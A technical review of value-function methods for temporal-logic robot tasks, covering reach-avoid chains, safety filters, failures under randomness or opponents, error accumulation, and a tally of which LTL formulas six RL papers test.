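For a plain "until" formula, q U r, the policy needs no memory. In each state, it takes the first step of the quickest plan that achieves the best score from there. For a nested formula such as "fetch a key, then go to the door", the policy needs one bit of memory to record whether the first stage is finished.

A policy that tracks the lowest safety margin so far can finish sooner than one that does not. Suppose a robot has already passed within 0.2 metres of an obstacle, so no plan can now score above 0.2. With tracking, the robot can go to any target with a margin of at least 0.2. Without it, the robot may drive on to a farther target with a margin of 3 and still score 0.2. In the paper's example, the policy with tracking takes two steps and the other takes four.

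When a task can be completed by satisfying either of two formulas, the paper's policy picks the one with the higher value in the first state and keeps to it. The paper states that its policies are optimal after any history, but this one can fail if another program controlled the robot earlier. Suppose the earlier robot, which can't leave whichever of two rooms it enters, has to reach *a* in one room or *b* in the other. If the policy picks *a* but the other program has already driven the robot into the room with *b*, the policy pursues a target it can't reach. A policy can avoid this by choosing the formula with the best score still achievable, given the whole history.

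The proofs also assume that the margins take only finitely many values. Otherwise, there may be no best achievable score. For example, if a robot's target margin rises from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 and so on, waiting longer always improves the score, so a policy can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it.

### Supervising another controller

The same values can serve as a safety filter for another controller. When the controller proposes an action, the filter calculates the best score still possible after that action, given everything that has happened so far. If the score is at least zero, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it replaces the action with the one that has the highest value.

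Like the run-time check of Hsu and colleagues, this keeps the task possible but doesn't make the system complete it. The filter does force completion if the task has a deadline. If the system in the two-state example has to reach state 1 within five steps, the filter allows four waits and then forces the move. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* proves that a filtered run satisfies its formula if the formula contains no "until" (counting "eventually" as an "until"), or if every "until" has a deadline.

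The researchers tested the filter on a Crazyflie drone that flew between the cells of a grid. The drone had to

- reach a worksite within 50 steps,
- stay away from the doors until it had a key,
- keep visiting a wood store and a saw forever, and
- stay safe throughout.

The controller under supervision only tried to reach the worksite. Without a filter, or with one for safety alone, the drone crashed or got trapped. With a filter for the whole formula, it completed the task. The theorem doesn't guarantee this result, because only the worksite has a deadline. A finite flight also can't show that the drone would keep visiting the wood and the saw forever.

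In another simulation, two agents had to stay exactly two cells apart while doing a similar task. One agent's controller steered it to fetch coffee or tea instead. The pair still completed the task with a filter for the whole formula, but deadlocked with a filter for safety alone.

### Which formulas the policies cover

The paper defines its class of formulas by seven rules. Here p and r are statements about the current state, and φ and ψ are formulas already in the class.

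| Formula | In words |
|---|---|
| p | p is true now |
| p U φ | p stays true until φ holds |
| X φ | φ holds from the next step |
| G p | p is always true |
| G((p₁ U r₁) ∧ … ∧ (p_N U r_N)) | the system keeps reaching every r, each with its own p true on the way |
| φ ∨ ψ | φ or ψ holds |
| p ∧ φ | p is true now and φ holds |

The class has no rule for joining two temporal formulas with "and", but many such conjunctions are equivalent to a formula in the class. Examples include the any-order tasks of Sharpless and colleagues and FG p ∧ GF r ("settle in p for good and keep visiting r"), which is equivalent to F G(p U (p ∧ r)).

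Every formula in the class therefore describes a finite chain of stages, possibly with choices along the way. After the last stage, the system either has nothing more to do, must keep some p true forever, or must keep reaching certain targets forever.

### Requests and answers

The formula G(p₁ ∨ F(p₂ ∧ F p₃)) has an equivalent in the class, although the paper gives it as an example of one that does not. A simpler formula of the same kind shows how to find the equivalent.

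Suppose a kitchen robot has to visit the sink after every use of a knife. If a means "using a knife" and b means "at the sink", the formula is G(a → F b), where the arrow means "if … then". Engineers often write requirements in this form, in which every request a gets an answer b. None of the seven rules produces the formula as it stands, but it is equivalent to

GF b ∨ F(b ∧ XG ¬a) ∨ G ¬a.

In words, the robot either keeps returning to the sink forever, visits the sink and never uses a knife again, or never uses a knife at all. We can check the equivalence by considering how often the robot visits the sink.

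- **Infinitely often.** Every use of a knife has a later visit, so G(a → F b) is true. The new formula is true because GF b is.
- **At least once, but only finitely often.** Every use up to the last visit has its answer, and any later use has none. So G(a → F b) is true exactly when the robot uses no knife after the last visit. The new formula is true in the same case. GF b is false, and each of the other two parts implies that no knife comes after the last visit. Conversely, if none does, the last visit makes F(b ∧ XG ¬a) true.
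- **Never.** No use of a knife gets an answer, so G(a → F b) is true only if there are no uses. The first two parts of the new formula are false, which leaves G ¬a.

The same reasoning works if "true" means "has a margin of at least c", so the two formulas also have the same score. If each action has only one possible outcome, the value of the request formula is the largest of three values, which come from a reach-avoid loop, a reach problem whose target includes being able to avoid knives from the next step on, and an avoid problem.

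For the paper's example, replace b with p₂ ∧ F p₃ and ¬a with p₁. This gives

(GF p₂ ∧ GF p₃) ∨ F(p₂ ∧ F p₃ ∧ XG p₁) ∨ G p₁.

The middle part still joins two temporal formulas, F p₃ and XG p₁, with "and". But F p₃ means that p₃ holds now or later, so F p₃ ∧ XG p₁ is equivalent to (p₃ ∧ XG p₁) ∨ X(p₁ U (p₃ ∧ G p₁)), which the rules do produce.

### When the order matters forever

Suppose that after the robot touches raw chicken (a), it must not touch the salad (z) until it has washed its hands (c). The formula is G(a → (¬z U c)). A robot that forever repeats the cycle chicken, wash, salad satisfies the formula, and one that repeats chicken, salad, wash does not. No formula built from a, c and z by the seven rules is equivalent to this one.

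1. Suppose there were such a formula. It would be true of the endless cycle chicken, wash, salad. All the stages of its chain would be complete after some finite number of steps, leaving only the ending.
2. Let a second robot copy this trajectory until those stages are complete, finish the current cycle, and then repeat chicken, salad, wash forever. It completes the same stages, because they depend only on the steps the two trajectories share.
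3. The ending can't distinguish the two trajectories. Whether G p is true depends only on which states occur. G(p U r) is equivalent to G(p ∨ r) ∧ GF r, so it depends only on which states occur and which recur forever. Both robots go through the same three states forever.
4. The formula is therefore true of the second robot too, although that robot keeps touching the salad with dirty hands. So the formula isn't equivalent to the hygiene rule.

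Adding one bit of memory to the state solves the problem. The bit is a flag that goes up when the robot touches chicken and comes down when it washes its hands. The rule becomes "never touch the salad while the flag is up, and have the flag down infinitely often", or G ¬(flag ∧ z) ∧ GF ¬flag, which is in the class. If the state already records whether the robot's hands are dirty, the robot doesn't need the extra bit.

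The flag is a small automaton, and the same method works for any LTL formula. Every LTL formula has a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has one or more pairs of bad and good sets. In the product of the system and this automaton, the formula becomes a disjunction of conditions of the form FG ¬bad ∧ GF good, one for each pair, and each condition is in the class. To satisfy the condition for a pair, the system has to reach a state from which it can keep visiting the good set without entering the bad set again. The product has a larger state space than the original system.

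### Chance breaks the rules for "or" and "until"

So far, each action has had only one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, the rule for "or" can give the wrong value. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a robot ends up at A or at B. The best probability of reaching A is 1/2, and the same is true for B, but the robot is certain to reach one of them. The rule takes the larger of the two values, so it gives 1/2 instead of 1. Sharpless and colleagues prove the rule by swapping the maximum over plans with the maximum over the two formulas. With random outcomes, an average over those outcomes comes between the two maxima, so the swap is no longer valid.

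Treating "A or B" as a single target solves this case, but some choices are harder to merge. Suppose the coin sends the kitchen robot either to a room where it repeatedly uses a knife and visits the sink, or to an office with neither knives nor a sink. The robot satisfies G(a → F b) with probability 1, while GF b and G ¬a each have probability 1/2, and F(b ∧ XG ¬a) has probability 0. The three-part formula is still equivalent to G(a → F b) on every trajectory, but the largest probability among its parts is half the true probability.

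The rule for "until" can also fail, because a chain has to fix the time at which a stage is complete before the rest of the trajectory is known. *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert, August 2026) shows how this happens when there is an opponent. In its example, a point starts at 0 on a line, an opponent can push it along the line at up to 1 metre per second, and the controller cannot affect its motion.

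| Part of the task | Time | Position |
|---|---|---|
| First target, early opening | between 1 and 2 seconds | below 1.5 metres |
| First target, late opening | between 3 and 4 seconds | below 2.75 metres |
| Forbidden, but only after the first target | from 2 to 3 seconds | 1.5 metres or below |
| Second target | between 4 and 5 seconds | anywhere |

The point completes this task whatever the opponent does. Just after 1 second it can be at most 1.5 metres along, so it is in the first target. That visit counts if the point then stays out of the forbidden region. If the point enters the region, it can be at most 2.5 metres along at 3 seconds, so it is in the first target again just afterwards, and the later visit counts instead.

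The chain of reach-avoid problems nevertheless gives a negative value. During the early opening, the opponent can still push the point into the forbidden region, so the continuation value is negative and the visit doesn't count. If the opponent then pushes right at full speed, the point is 3 metres along at 3 seconds and misses the late opening.

A coin toss has the same effect. Suppose the point moves right at full speed for 2 seconds, and the toss then decides whether it continues or turns back. The point still always completes the task, but the chain gives a success probability of 1/2, whichever opening the chain uses.

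Hirsch and colleagues prove that the "until" rule holds against an opponent if the task "obey the constraints until time s, then do the rest" never gets easier as s gets later. A sequence of targets meets this condition if the constraints never get stricter from one stage to the next. Reach-always-avoid also meets it, as does visiting several targets in any order under a shared constraint. The hospital robot's task doesn't meet it, because the bins become forbidden only after the robot has washed.

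When the condition fails, the chain's value can be too low but, if computed exactly, not too high. The controller can settle on a moment of completion and then carry out the rest of the task well, so the true value is at least as good as the chain's. The same reasoning applies to probabilities. A chain can therefore classify an achievable task as impossible.

The August paper also handles "or" against an opponent, by keeping the alternatives in a single problem. Suppose a robot must reach A and then C, or B and then D, with the same constraint throughout. After it reaches A, the remaining task is "reach C, or reach B and then D", and the value of that whole task becomes the target margin at A. For the coin that leads to A or B, the same construction gives the single target "A or B" and the correct probability of 1.

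These theorems cover worst-case disturbances over a fixed time, not probabilities. Other papers from 2026, including the work of Pan and colleagues and *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, deal with probabilities, but only for one target and one unsafe set. As of late 2026, there seems to be no general theorem that splits the probability of satisfying a formula into a chain of reach-avoid probabilities. For a finite system with a known transition graph, one can still use the older method, which turns the whole formula into one problem of reaching an accepting end component.

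### Errors along the chain

The theorems also assume exact values, while an RL agent has only estimates. A chain may be unreliable even if each link is fairly reliable. The table gives the probability of completing the whole chain if the links succeed or fail independently.

| Success rate per link | 10 links | 50 links | 128 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
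| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

A policy would complete a chain of 128 targets, the longest in the VDPPO experiments, in 90% of runs only if each link failed at most about once in 1,200 attempts.

Real links are not independent. Suppose each of ten links would fail in 5% of runs. The chain succeeds 95% of the time if the failures all occur in the same runs, perhaps those with a difficult starting position, but only 50% of the time if no two occur in the same run. A policy can also finish one link in a position that was rare in the next policy's training, which lowers the next link's success rate.

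Errors in the estimated values spread backwards through the chain, because each link's target margin contains the next link's estimated value. Taking maxima and minima doesn't enlarge an error, so the total error grows at most in proportion to the number of links. If each of ten networks adds an error of up to 0.05, the first value can be wrong by up to 0.5.

Overestimates do more harm than underestimates because the robot chooses the place with the highest continuation value. In the example with two keys, a network that wrongly gave the nearer key a positive value would send the robot into the room it can't leave. The risk grows with the number of places to choose from. If there are 100 dead ends and the network wrongly gives each a positive value with probability 0.01, independently, the chance of at least one error is 63%. A safety filter that used the same faulty values would let the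 robot enter a dead end.

Discounting causes another error, even if the networks are perfect. In the safe corridor, the discounted equation of Hsu and colleagues with γ = 0.99 classified the target as reachable only from up to 68 cells away. Dividing a longer route into links doesn't help, because the discounted value of each link becomes the target margin of the one before. A route of K cells therefore has the value 2γᴷ − 1 however many links it has. For ten links of ten cells each, this is −0.27. A greedy policy would still complete the route, since the value rises with every step towards the next target. But a filter that checks the sign of the value would overrule any other controller from the first step, although the task is possible.

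## How many tested formulas are reach-avoid chains

A rule like the one about raw chicken and salad is easy to invent but matters in practice only if people give robots tasks of that kind. The formulas that RL researchers use in their experiments are some evidence of whether they do. The count below covers a small sample of the field: six papers, all on navigation or simple manipulation.

### Five classes

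All the examples come from Guo and colleagues, whose tests include every class. Single letters stand for marked cells in the LetterWorld grid, and colours stand for areas in ZoneEnv.

| Class | Example | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Single reach-avoid | (¬blue ∧ ¬green) U yellow | reach yellow without touching blue or green first |
| Ordered chain | ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U (d ∧ (¬e U f)))) | reach b, d and f in that order, avoiding a different letter at each stage |
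| Choice or free order | F(a ∧ (¬b U c)) ∧ F d | go from a to c without touching b, and visit d at any time |
| Permanent ending | GF blue ∧ GF green ∧ G ¬(yellow ∨ magenta) | keep visiting blue and green, and never touch yellow or magenta |
| Recurring memory | GF(e ∧ (¬a U f)) ∧ G ¬(c ∨ d) | keep going from e to f without touching a in between, and never touch c or d |

If each action has only one possible outcome, chains of reach-avoid problems can solve the first four classes, ending in a loop or an avoid problem where necessary. In the recurring memory class, however, a robot that repeats the cycle e, f, a forever satisfies the last formula, while one that repeats e, a, f does not, although both visit the same cells. As with the hygiene rule, a finite chain can't distinguish the two cycles unless the state includes a bit that records whether the robot has visited a since it left e.

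### Doubtful cases

Some formulas look more complicated than they are, so the count follows these rules.

- **Ignore any part that the rest of the formula implies.** In F d ∧ (¬f U (d ∧ F b)), the second part already requires a visit to d, so this is an ordered chain.
- **Treat "or" between places as one larger target.** The formula ¬green U ((blue ∨ magenta) ∧ (¬green U yellow)) is therefore a chain with two stages.
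- **Put a task with both free order and a permanent condition under "permanent ending".**
- **Use "recurring memory" only if the order of visits within an endless cycle matters.** One task from Manganaris and colleagues is GF(g₁ ∧ XF g₂) ∧ G ¬o. It seems to prescribe an order, but any robot that keeps visiting both goals and avoids o satisfies it, so it has a permanent ending.
- **Count a random template once, however many formulas it can produce.** The same goes for formulas in a length test that have the same length and differ only in their colours.

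The hardest formula to classify was

(a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d → F(e ∧ F(f ∧ F g))) U (h ∧ F i).

The left side of its "until" refers to the future, and the decomposition rule for "until" can fail in that case. Write p for "on a, b, c or d", φ for F(e ∧ F(f ∧ F g)) and ψ for h ∧ F i. Only the last visit to p before ψ matters, because any visits to e, f and g that follow it also follow every earlier visit to p. The formula is therefore equivalent to

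(¬p U ψ) ∨ F(p ∧ φ ∧ X(¬p U ψ)).

The task is finite and gives the robot a choice. The robot can avoid the four letters until it reaches h and then go to i. Otherwise, it must also visit e, f and g in order after its last visit to one of the four.

### The count

| Paper | Single | Ordered chain | Choice or free order | Permanent ending | Recurring memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LTL2Action* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
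| Jackermeier and Abate (DeepLTL) | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Guo and colleagues (GenZ-LTL) | 2 | 14 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Manganaris and colleagues (ACQL) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Sharpless and colleagues (VDPPO) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Pannacci and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **2** | **23** | **12** | **15** | **2** |

The DeepLTL row consists of two random templates, two examples of infinite tasks, and the eight finite formulas that Guo and colleagues reused. It leaves out DeepLTL's other eight finite formulas and the rest of its infinite tasks. The GenZ-LTL row leaves out the eight reused formulas to avoid counting them twice. If they are included, nine of the 16 finite formulas in the GenZ-LTL experiments are ordered chains, and the other seven are tasks with a choice or free order.

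In the VDPPO row, the test with targets in a fixed order has a permanent ending because the vehicle must keep avoiding obstacles after it reaches the last target. If it had to avoid them only until then, the test would be an ordered chain.

Of the 54 entries, 52 belong to the four classes that chains can solve. The exact percentage means little because the entries differ greatly in size. For example, one of the two task families in *LTL2Action* contains more than 5 × 10³⁹ tasks but counts as a single entry. This family's formulas have up to 75 symbols in training and up to 210 in the tests of longer tasks, but they all combine ordered sequences that the agent can work through in parallel.

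### How researchers choose the formulas

Part of this result follows from the way researchers generate tasks. Jackermeier and Abate drew random test formulas from two templates,

F(p₁ ∧ F(p₂ ∧ F p₃)) and ¬p₁ U (p₂ ∧ (¬p₃ U p₄)),

and filled in the propositions at random. Both are short sequences of reach-avoid steps, which is also the form of the tasks that DeepLTL trains on. The hand-written formulas in the same paper are more varied.

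Researchers also reuse tasks from earlier papers. *LTL2Action* introduced its two task families in 2021, along with the versions of LetterWorld and ZoneEnv that later papers adopted. Jackermeier and Abate kept both environments, and Guo and colleagues kept the environments and half of their finite formulas. In 2026, Pannacci and colleagues again trained on parallel sequences, with and without something to avoid. Reusing tasks makes results easier to compare, but later papers also tend to omit the types of task that the first paper omitted.

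The methods rule out some formulas. *LTL2Action* and the method of Pannacci and colleagues work only for tasks that a finite run can complete. Pannacci and colleagues also prepared automata for a fixed set of 10,000 training formulas, because translating new formulas during training would have taken too long. Guo and colleagues left RAD-embeddings out of their tests on infinite-horizon tasks because its automata can't represent them. ACQL's automata exclude reach-and-stay tasks.

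Sharpless and colleagues note that their general theorem covers every formula in their paper. All six VDPPO entries therefore belong to a class that chains can solve, so they don't show how common such tasks are elsewhere.

### Safety conditions that have no effect

Guo and colleagues wrote eight of the finite formulas themselves, and some of the negations in these have no effect. For example, one formula contains F(¬(f ∨ g ∨ h) U a), which is equivalent to F a because "eventually" lets the "until" begin at any moment, including the moment the robot reaches a. The robot can therefore visit f, g and h any number of times before reaching a, although the negation appears to forbid this.

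Seven of the 16 finite formulas are impossible to violate in a finite run, because the robot can always start the task again. In F(a ∧ (¬b U c)) ∧ F d, for example, a robot that touches b on the way from a to c can return to a and try again. Yet the paper reports that GCRL-LTL violated six of these seven formulas, in up to 15% of runs, which suggests that the paper's measure of violations also counts other kinds of failure.

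An agent that works on one subgoal at a time can therefore make mistakes on these formulas and still satisfy them. The nine other finite formulas test safety more strictly, since one wrong step can make any of them impossible to satisfy.

### Would other formulas lower the success rates?

The finite formulas allow a limited test of whether agents do worse on tasks that aren't simple ordered chains. The following results are averages of the success rates that Guo and colleagues report for each class.

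| Agent | Nine ordered chains | Seven tasks with a choice or free order |
|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| DeepLTL | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| LTL2Action | 0.39 | 0.40 |

None of the four agents did clearly worse on the tasks with a choice or free order than on the ordered chains, so these results don't suggest that the agents' success depended on the many ordered chains in the test set. The evidence is weak because the two kinds of task were mostly in different environments, with six of the nine ordered chains in ZoneEnv and five of the seven other tasks in LetterWorld. Free order can make a task easier, since the agent may start with whichever place is nearest.

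The two formulas with recurring memory are a weaker test than they appear. GenZ-LTL never touched a permanently forbidden letter on either, but a robot can satisfy GF(e ∧ (¬a U f)) ∧ G ¬(c ∨ d) by going back and forth between e and f without ever touching a. That simpler plan solves a task with a permanent ending and needs no record of when the robot last touched a. The other formula has a similar shortcut. Adding GF a to the first formula would remove its shortcut, because the robot would have to keep visiting a, but not between e and the next f. An agent that merely kept visiting all three letters could then fail by settling into the wrong order.

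None of the 54 entries has the request-and-answer form G(a → F b), although engineers often write requirements this way. Manganaris and colleagues open their paper with a nursing robot that must keep making its rounds in a given order unless an emergency occurs. If the order is strict, that task needs recurring memory, and the emergency is a request that needs an answer. Their six test formulas include neither feature. The nursery task that Bozkurt and colleagues used in 2019, where a robot had to alert an adult if the baby woke up, came closer to the request-and-answer form.

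More formulas with recurring memory would probably affect VDPPO more than GenZ-LTL or DeepLTL. The latter two follow an automaton that already keeps the necessary record, so such a formula gives them an endless series of reach-avoid subgoals. A designer would have to add the missing bit to the state before using VDPPO's decomposition.

The choice of environment may favour chain methods more than the choice of formulas does. *LTL2Action* includes a small test with two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. The task is either "blue, then red" or "blue, then green", with equal probability. An agent that heads for blue without considering the next colour succeeds only half the time, although both formulas are ordered chains with two stages. By contrast, Manganaris and colleagues ran their simulated comparisons in open spaces where the only obstacles were those specified in the formulas.

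Pannacci and colleagues found an even larger effect of the environment. They scored a success as 1, a violation as −1 and an unfinished run as 0. On tasks with something to avoid throughout, an agent given the true labels averaged 0.992 in a grid world, but the same method averaged 0.002 in FlatWorld, where movement is continuous.

None of the six papers samples formulas from the full grammar of LTL or takes them from a collection of engineering requirements, so their results don't show how success rates would change on a wider selection. Pannacci and colleagues come closest, by testing their agent on larger versions of its training tasks. In the grid world, its average score on avoidance tasks fell from 0.990 to 0.962 when the tasks had more parallel sequences and to 0.767 when the sequences were longer. These tasks follow the same pattern as the training tasks, so the drop reflects their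 size and not a new kind of formula.
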